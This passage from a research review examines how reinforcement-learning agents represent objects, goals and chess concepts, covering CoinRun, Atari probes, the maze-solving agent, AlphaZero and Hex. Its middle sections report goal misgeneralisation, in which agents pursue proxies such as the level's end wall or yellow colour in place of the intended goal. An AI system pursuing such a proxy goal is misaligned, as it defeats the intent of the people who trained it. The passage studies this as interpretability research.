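One example involves the coin and the long wall at the end of every CoinRun level. Suppose a network's value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods give the right answer on every training level, so training does little to favor either. An attribution map of the second network would show the wall lowering the estimate. This would correctly describe the network's arithmetic, even though walls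 are no threat to the agent. The two networks would differ only on a level that separated the cues. A wall without a coin would raise the first network's estimate by 1 point and lower the second's by 1. Researchers have separated such cues by moving the coin, and some CoinRun agents then ignore it.

Pong has a pair of cues like this that went unnoticed for years. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions using only a list of readable quantities, such as the position of each object and the distance between two of them. They turned each trained agent into a decision tree so they could follow every choice. Their Pong agent largely ignored the ball and acted on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's. The game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball with a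 small delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%.

Ordinary convolutional agents had a similar weakness. When the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing, these agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Earlier importance maps had marked the player, the ball and the enemy, which seemed a sensible focus. Because the unfamiliar sight of a screen without an enemy might itself disrupt a network, the researchers also made a version in which the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They treat the results from both versions as evidence against the maps. Removing the enemy from the list of readable quantities produced an agent that could play with or without a visible opponent.

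In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), Pong agents appeared to learn a much better strategy against an opponent that always followed the ball than against one that followed it only part of the time. The paper's explanation is that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

Giving an agent the objects directly only partly solves the problem. In tests on altered Atari games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that agents with object-based inputs coped better mainly when the game's appearance changed. They still relied on shortcuts when its rules changed, so an agent can have accurate information about every object and still act on the wrong one.

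### Looking for objects in Atari agents

The CoinRun developers labelled their features by eye. Atari games allow a more objective test, because the console keeps the positions of objects in its 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues used the games' source code to work out what each byte stored. They identified 308 variables across 22 games, including the positions of balls, ghosts and missiles, the score, and the number of lives left. They then trained linear probes to predict each variable from a network's output.

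Each probe was given an F1 score, which combines how many of its answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the most common value gave a mean of 0.14 on screens from random play. An encoder trained to recognise which screens and patches follow one another in time, with no labels or rewards, reached 0.68. A network trained directly on the labels reached 0.82, which is roughly the most to expect from a network of this size. An untrained network with random weights scored 0.44. Such a network scrambles the screen but keeps much of its information, so a probe's score is hard to interpret without this comparison.

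These networks were encoders that didn't play the games. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained to play with PPO for 50 million steps. On screens from the agents' own play, probes averaged 0.27 on the trained agents' features and 0.38 on an untrained network's. The trained agents' features scored higher only in Tennis. The Pong agent won with the maximum score of 21, but probes reached only 0.09 on its features. Probes on the self-supervised encoder's features reached 0.79 on the same screens, so the screens did contain the information.

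The Pong agent may still have represented the ball despite this result. The researchers call the result preliminary, and the test was hard to pass. Each probe had to predict the exact value of a byte out of 256 possibilities, so a guess that was off by one pixel counted as a miss. The probes also read the agent's last hidden layer, just before the policy and value outputs, where the network may have already discarded information it no longer needed.

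The choice of layer can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studies an agent for Heist, a maze game in which the player collects up to three coloured keys, opens the matching locks and takes a gem. Probes in one of the later convolutional layers identified the object the agent had to collect next with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.8% in the second fully connected layer and to chance in the third. Someone who probed only that last layer would have concluded that the agent didn't represent its target. The low Atari scores are therefore good evidence that object positions are hard to read near the output, but weak evidence about the layers where the CoinRun developers found their detectors.

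More recently, Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to predict the next screens of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. Probes on the raw pixels scored −1.31, so the networks had made the ball's position much easier to read. For the paddle, probes on the networks scored above 0.99, but probes on the raw pixels did too, so that result is not evidence of anything the networks had learned.

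Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that its predictions changed more as the push got stronger, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang offers this as evidence that the network uses these directions, but the evidence is weak because a stronger push in almost any direction should change the output more, and the experiment included no random directions for comparison. It also measured only how much the predictions changed. A convincing test would show the predicted ball moving left when the activations were pushed towards "left".

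### The diversity hypothesis

Most of the readable features in the CoinRun network were in one layer, 2b. The network's developers noticed that this layer represents the positions of objects, and that CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects from level to level, which may explain why the layer's features were readable. The game has few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised the colour combinations that identify them. The game's rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that the developers could hardly decipher.

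The diversity hypothesis is that features tend to become interpretable at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. A network trained on only a few game levels can memorise them, and what it memorises need not be anything a person would recognise. With enough different game levels, memorising stops working and the network has to learn features that apply to new ones. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis don't expect diversity to be sufficient in every case, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

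To test the idea, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 fixed levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the feature ratings are also averaged over the two researchers.

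| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed over 99% of its own training levels, so training performance did not reveal the difference. The value function of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The agent's features picked out irrelevant background objects.

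The ratings were noisy. At 100 levels, one researcher gave an agent 52.5% and the other gave the same agent 8.75%. The developers also admit that the raters weren't fully blind, because a smooth value curve suggests a small number of levels. They say they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

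Part of the link between interpretability and generalisation follows from how the researchers defined interpretability. Raters marked a feature down if background objects affected the value, but relying on the background is also a form of overfitting, which makes an agent fail on new levels. The jump from 14% to 85% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but a stricter test would rate the features without looking at their effect on the value.

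Generated levels also help researchers test whether a network groups screens by meaning or by appearance. When researchers project the features of Atari agents onto a flat map, screens with similar pixels end up close together. But Atari scenarios are fixed, so screens that mean the same thing usually look the same too, and researchers can't tell from the map which similarity the network has learned. Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes versions of CoinRun and Heist, has situations that are similar in meaning but differ in layout. Researchers have used it to look for semantic clustering, in which such situations lie close together in the network's features despite their different pixels.

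The Heist agent is a partial test of the diversity hypothesis, since it has the CoinRun agent's compact design and was trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Its first layer contained specialised channels that could each identify one type of object with over 90% accuracy: five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. But in the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all of these objects and differed mainly in how strongly they responded. When the researcher placed different objects at the end of the same corridor and replayed the same moves, the channels' activity followed almost the same course each time, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations from a larger dictionary of features, didn't separate the objects either.

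Training on diverse levels therefore didn't give this agent one channel per object, at least where its probes worked best. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that Heist always requires the keys in the same order, so training wasn't diverse in that respect. But the hypothesis is still loosely defined. The CoinRun developers themselves ask how to define a level of abstraction precisely and how much diversity is enough. Until those questions are answered, almost any result can be made to fit the hypothesis.

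Image-recognition results also make a simple link between capability and readable features less likely. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses from people who judged where features in six vision networks responded and what they represented. Foundation models, which learn general-purpose features without relying on a fixed set of class labels, were consistently harder to interpret than supervised networks of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any task examined. The networks differ in both training and capability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Features were easier to interpret when they responded in small, well-defined parts of the image, as the CoinRun detectors do.

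## Can an agent's goal be found inside the network?

An agent can detect an object without trying to reach it. The CoinRun network's value estimate depended partly on coins, but the coin was always at the far right during training, so researchers had to move it to find out what the agent was pursuing.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers also tested the published agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues that found the coin and buzzsaw detectors. That agent also ran past the coin unless it bumped into it by chance.

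Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In another example, a maze game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Koch and colleagues trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display.

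How often an agent collects the moved coin is a poor measure of the problem, because the coin is often in the agent's path anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training collected it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoids monsters and lava.

Even slightly more varied training helps, but someone has to know which two cues to separate. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it about a third as often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

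### Looking for the goal in the value function

Koch and colleagues then examined the network with the tools from *Understanding RL Vision*. The coin seemed to receive positive attribution on ordinary levels, but mostly did not on levels where it had been moved. When they repeated the search for features on screens with randomly placed coins, they no longer found a feature for the coin alone. Several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

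Hilton accepted the behavioural result but raised technical problems with this analysis. The published agent was trained on the original game, which shows the agent's speed in the corner of the screen, while the tests used a later version without that display, so the screens were even less familiar to the network than the researchers had realised. The researchers had also used the altered levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. A coin direction might still have affected the value, but too weakly for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their attribution on the altered ones.

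Even a real drop in attribution could occur either because the early layers respond less to a coin in an odd place or because the later layers give the same response less weight. Hilton also warned that the patches that activate a feature most strongly are extreme cases, so coins can appear in most of them even if the feature depends on coins only slightly.

In a later version of the paper, Koch and colleagues avoided having to choose features by measuring the value function's output. They compared 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This result and Hilton's can both be right because they come from different networks. In Hilton's network, mistakenly detecting a coin had briefly raised the value by three percentage points.

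The value function seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test whether the policy had the same goal, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal should stop at the wall, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it got there, even though the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the value function share most of their network, yet they had learned different substitutes for the coin. Inferring the agent's goal from its value function would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

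### An agent with two destinations

The most detailed search for a goal inside a reinforcement-learning agent was done on another of these networks, trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version trained on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The agent could not earn the reward every time just by going to the corner, because it still had to find the cheese within that region. The network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory.

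When the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. The researchers collected 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A statistical model predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

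Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, even if walls make the route long. An agent that planned the shortest route would consider only the number of steps. The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weak, since the accuracy of the model predicting the agent's choice only fell to 81.7% without the straight-line distance from the decision square. But the model does show that the agent's choice between the two destinations depends on the maze and isn't random.

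One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. By moving the cheese around, the researchers found 11 channels whose activations were high at the cheese's location. They then tested these channels with activation patching, replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, the swap should not affect the agent's route when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but should change it when the locations differ.

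Across 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers also measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
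|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But these channels also had a larger effect than the other channels when the location stayed the same, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may instead have happened to pick channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's moves.

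### Pointing the agent somewhere else

If these channels guide the agent to the cheese, editing them should send it elsewhere. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5 at the position of a chosen square. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and tried every square as a target. For a direct path of *t* steps from the start, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

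P = (π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁))^(1/*t*).

This score doesn't automatically fall as the path gets longer. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, while editing all 11 channels, with a smaller push of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

These scores aren't success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a wrong step about 3% of the time. Its success rate would be higher, because an agent that takes a wrong step and turns back may still arrive. Some squares were also much easier targets than others. For the largest mazes, one member of the team guessed, without calculating, that the edits worked about half the time for targets in the top left and about 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right.

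Retargeting failed mostly for squares far from the path between the agent's start in the bottom left and the top-right corner. When the researchers patched in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right. The edits raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from that path, but often not by enough to overcome the agent's tendency to go to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of guiding the agent to cheese, just as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

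### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also made a steering vector from two runs of the network, both with the mouse at its starting square:

*v* = (activations with cheese) − (activations without cheese).

They then subtracted *v* from the same layer at every later step. At the starting square, the subtraction trivially leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The activations are different elsewhere in the maze, so the same vector might not work there. In 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

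Several results suggest that subtracting the vector mostly kept the network from detecting the cheese, rather than removing the agent's goal of reaching it. In some mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the agent's moves as taking the cheese away. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector also didn't make the agent seek cheese more often. This fits a signal that cheese is present, since strengthening that signal adds little when the network already detects the cheese. If the vector had instead controlled how strongly the agent pursued cheese, doubling it should have had some effect.

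The same doubt applies to channel 55. Moving a pin on a driver's map changes where the driver goes, but the pin is information about the destination, not the driver's reason for going there. The researchers reply that any motivation must consist of simple operations that aren't themselves motivations. On this view, a cheese-seeking motivation is whatever computation draws the agent to the place where the cheese normally is, and channel 55 is part of that computation. That is a reasonable use of "motivation", but it weakens the claim. The edits show that the network stores a target location that the policy uses, but they don't show where the network chooses between cheese and corner.

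A second vector may come closer to that choice. The researchers altered each maze so that the mouse could reach a point further up in the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

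### Is a goal an internal state at all?

So far, the search has assumed that there is a goal to find. Koch and colleagues did not assume this. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The later version of their paper makes the idea precise by comparing two explanations of a path through a grid. One is an agent heading for some square, and the other is a "device" that reacts by fixed rules to whatever is directly in front of it. If both are equally likely at the outset,

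p(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device),

where each term on the right is the probability that this kind of system would produce the path. For simulated paths that reliably led to the wrong square, the answer was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they happened to meet a memorised route, it was 0.0674. The calculation never looks inside the system, but someone has to list the possible goals beforehand.

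Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internal states. One of their arguments is that a goal can be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow.

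Koch and colleagues had found a similar case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Before that test, "reach the gem" and "reach the yellow thing" described the agent equally well. Channel 55 is ambiguous in the same way, since a channel that follows cheese might also follow other yellow objects. An experiment can resolve each such ambiguity, but there is always a finer distinction to test.

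Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different networks, or different parts of one network, can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. The maze network partly supports their argument, since it pursues the cheese through 11 channels and through other mechanisms that haven't been found. But the classifiers looked for a code shared by separately trained networks, so their failure is weak evidence against the method of Mini and colleagues, who looked for a signal in one network's activations and changed it.

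*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Any system can be described as pursuing some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have that temperature as its goal. An observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary. The agent's boundary is also a choice, and could enclose the whole network or only the last few layers. If we draw it just after the layer that contains channel 55, the edit to that channel changes only what the agent observes and nothing inside the agent.

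This argument is a strong objection to the claim that Mini and colleagues found *the* goal of the maze agent, but a weaker objection to their measurements. The 40% and 11% figures are the same wherever we draw the boundary and whatever we call the channels, and we can use them to predict what the agent will do after an edit. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

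*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats goals as representations that control rational behaviour and combine with knowledge about the world. It cites a standard test from animal research in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat with a goal should soon stop going to the old place, while a rat with a habit will keep going there. By this test, the maze agent's trips to an empty corner look like a habit, though not a fixed sequence of moves, because the agent finds its way to the corner through mazes it has never seen. Its pursuit of cheese looks more like a goal, because a new location, real or edited, often produces a suitable new route. That ability fails far from the path to the corner, so the maze agent has at most part of what Abel and Ho mean by a goal.

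### Newer evidence from trained agents

A goal could also be a compact description of many choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents from scratch to find a coloured shape in mazes, with a different target for each. Eight copies of each agent then had further training, each on a different red or black target, which made 108 agents in all. They let each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, with 100 episodes per pair. They then tried to summarise an agent's choices by giving each object a single score, so that

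P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects.

The agents were still attracted to features of the first target after training on the second, and reversing the order of the two targets could change their final preferences considerably. Shape usually influenced them more than colour, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues saw with the yellow star, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young then predicted preferences from an agent's training history, using a model with only a few hidden variables. The experiments don't show whether anything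 in the networks corresponds to the model's variables, but an observer who only wants to predict choices may not need to know.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) edits representations in agents that receive their goal as an input. These agents learn a vector ψ(*s*) for each state *s* and a vector ψ(*g*) for the goal, and the similarity between the two acts as an internal reward. The researchers set the vectors for all the states in one room to −ψ(*g*), the opposite of the goal vector. The agent then systematically avoided that room, both during and after training. The edit changed how attractive the room was without changing its location, which the cheese vector never clearly did. But the designers had built the goal into the agent, so they knew which vector to reverse, while researchers studying the maze network would first have to find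 a goal vector.

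## Does AlphaZero represent human chess concepts?

Over centuries, chess players have named many concepts for judging a position, and programmers have turned many of them into code, so researchers have plenty to look for in a chess network. Earlier studies had found human concepts in networks trained on photographs or text, but those networks could have learned the concepts from the people who made the data. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have learned human concepts from human games.

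McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network during training. The program kept playing new games, running 800 search simulations before each move, and the network learned to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game. The researchers studied the network without the search, so their results describe what it computes from a position before AlphaZero tries out any moves.

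### Reading a concept from 16,384 activations

The network has 20 main layers, called residual blocks because each one adds its result to its input. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of block, concept and saved copy of the network, using the 16,384 activations after that block.

Ninety-three of the concepts are Stockfish 8's scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, space and so on, for each side and each phase of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, and most of these are narrower.

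The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe. For concepts with a numerical value, they used another 30,000 to choose the probe's settings and 30,000 more to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the answers were yes. They used the same positions for every copy of the network, so a change in accuracy from one copy to the next had to come from the network.

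With 16,384 weights, a probe could easily fit accidents of its training positions. The researchers therefore chose the weights *w* and constant *b* to minimise

average of (*w* · *z* + *b* − *c*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … ),

where *z* is the list of activations and *c* is the correct value of the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, they first passed the score through the function σ. A weight stays above zero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The researchers tried values of λ between 0.003 and 0.01 for numerical concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for the others.

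They scored probes for numerical concepts by *r*², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

### What a rise in accuracy means

A layer can lose information about the position but cannot add any, so all the information about the position in any layer's activations was already in the network's input. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so two positions that produce identical activations at one layer also produce identical activations at every later layer.

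A layer can make information easier to read, however. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to someone who looks at it. A small example shows how this works for a linear probe. Let *a* be 1 if White has a queen and 0 if not, let *b* be the same for Black, and let the concept be "exactly one side has a queen". If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of *a* and *b* does better than always answering ½, so *r*² is 0. Now add a layer with two units that compute

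max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*).

Their sum is 1 when exactly one side has a queen and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on this layer has an *r*² of 1. The layer extracts this answer from information already in the input.

A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next means that the concept has become easier to recover with a linear probe, but it doesn't show that later layers use the concept. A fall in accuracy could mean that the network has discarded the information or now encodes it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover.

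This is why the researchers also fitted probes to the raw input. The published version of the study adds a comparison with the untrained network, whose random weights also transform the board. In another control, the probes had to predict random numbers, and they scored zero everywhere. Nothing can predict fresh random numbers on new positions, so this control would mainly catch mistakes in the procedure, such as test positions leaking into the training data.

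### Which concepts the probes found, and where

For many concepts, accuracy stayed low in every layer of the network until about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, it rose quickly over the early layers and typically levelled off by the tenth. The table shows some of the main patterns McGrath and colleagues report.

| Concept | What it measures | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
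| Total score | Stockfish's overall judgment of the position | *r*² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Queen capture | Whether a side can take the opponent's queen | High accuracy, rising over the early layers |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for attacks on pieces | Fairly low, with an early peak and then a sharp drop |
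| Imbalance | Stockfish's bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops | Early peak, then a sharp drop |
| One side's piece count | The simple total value of its pieces | Easy to predict at every layer, even from the raw input |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their side's only bishop | Low even at its best |

A probe can predict one side's piece count from the input alone, so that result is no evidence of learning. The result for total score is much better evidence, because total score combines all of Stockfish's other scores and probes predicted it very poorly early in training. Still, an *r*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained.

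Among the worst 0.05% of its predictions for the total score, the probe rated 12 positions as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score need not account for a capture that is about to happen, because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation must account for the capture. The probe's errors in these positions therefore seem to come from this difference between the two programs, which would be hard to explain if the probe had merely fitted noise.

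Low scores are harder to interpret. Many of the badly predicted concepts involve pawns. A side has up to eight of them, so a probe may need weights for many squares, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Similarly, if a channel marks the queen whenever she is in danger, a sparse probe might read only the squares where queens most often get captured and miss the rest, even though the channel marks her on any square.

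The sharp drops suggest that the network uses some concepts as intermediate steps. It may compute threats early, use them to work out something else, and then no longer need them in an easily readable form. Anyone who probed only the last layer would miss these concepts, just as they would miss the Heist agent's target.

### How the value function changed during training

Probes show what is readable inside the network, but not how it relates to the network's judgment of a position. McGrath and colleagues studied this separately by trying to predict the value function's output *v* from a list of concept values *c*:

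*v* ≈ tanh(*w* · *c* + *b*).

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). In the simplest version, *c* contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights had settled near the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

The researchers then used six of Stockfish's scores, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material and space were the first to gain weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights became substantial only from 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many concepts inside the network. An earlier version of the study described space as emerging late, so the early importance of material is more certain than the exact order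 of the other scores.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, described a similar progression before seeing the other results. He reviewed games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The copy from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games against the copy from 32,000 steps. The copy from 64,000 steps was stronger than the one from 32,000 mainly because it evaluated king safety better.

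This agreement makes it more likely that the changing weights reflect real changes in how AlphaZero plays. But the regression doesn't use the network's internal activations. Stockfish's code computed the concept values from the board, so a large weight for mobility shows only that AlphaZero tends to favour positions that Stockfish considers mobile. The network could favour the same positions without representing mobility. The weights also don't show which concepts can be read from the network. Probes could read imbalance from the early layers, yet its weight in the value function ended up close to zero.

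AlphaZero networks can represent similar concepts and still play differently. The probe results from a second training run were much like those from the first. But when the researchers compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez opening, two gave one standard reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favored a different reply almost as strongly.

### What the probes leave open

McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. There is also no value of *r*² above which a concept is definitely present. They find a sharp rise in *r*² from one layer to the next more convincing than a high *r*² alone, because the rise suggests that the network has just computed something.

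Changing the board to test whether the network uses a concept is difficult, because chess concepts depend on each other. Suppose a queen is under attack but also shields its king from check. Moving it to safety would end the attack on the queen but put the king in check, which changes two concepts at once.

The concepts also cover only part of what the network does. Accuracy for most of them stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing things that weren't on the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* addresses this by searching for concepts without using labels.

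### Testing both representation and use in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied an existing AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, combining probes with tests of how it plays. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agent played on a 9×9 board, and its network had eight layers of 512 units.

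The researchers chose nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Two of the concepts describe cells that a player shouldn't fill. For example, a dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player fills it.

For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. Their control was harder to pass than predicting random numbers. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the original information but left no meaningful Hex patterns. Then they ran these boards through the network and trained new probes on the results. A concept's selectivity is the accuracy of the ordinary probe minus that of the control probe.

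Selectivity was high when a pattern was already connected to the edges of the board, so that using it would win the game immediately, and slightly lower when the pattern would help only later. Two patterns called ladders had low selectivity because the control probes also detected them easily. This may be because ladders occur only along the edges and so have few possible positions. Accuracy alone would have overstated how well the network represents ladders.

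To test whether the agent could use each concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept on which the agent would win if it made the right moves and lose otherwise. On a bridge board, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the agent has to fill the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with the concepts that describe cells to avoid, and in 25% of those tests it still made moves that couldn't affect the result.

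The agent may have had the concept despite those wasted moves. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so useless moves carried no penalty once a win was certain. In one position where a single move would have ended the game, the agent usually preferred a move that won one turn later. But probes for dead and captured cells scored lower than those for other concepts, which suggests that the network represented them less clearly because they mattered less to winning.

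The agent began to pass the tests before probes of its network became more accurate. The researchers conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by training to match the search's choices. This is plausible, and the network's own move choices also improved later than the search's. If so, a probe can miss a concept that the complete agent already uses.

Even this study doesn't show that the agent uses the representation the probes found. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent played badly on the boards where the network failed to represent the concept, and they didn't change any activations. They also point out that an agent could pass every test of a helpful concept by following one rule, to interrupt a chain that is about to win. The agent's results differed somewhat between concepts, so that rule probably doesn't fully explain them, but the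 tests can't rule out that it explains much of the agent's performance.

### Human words for Go positions

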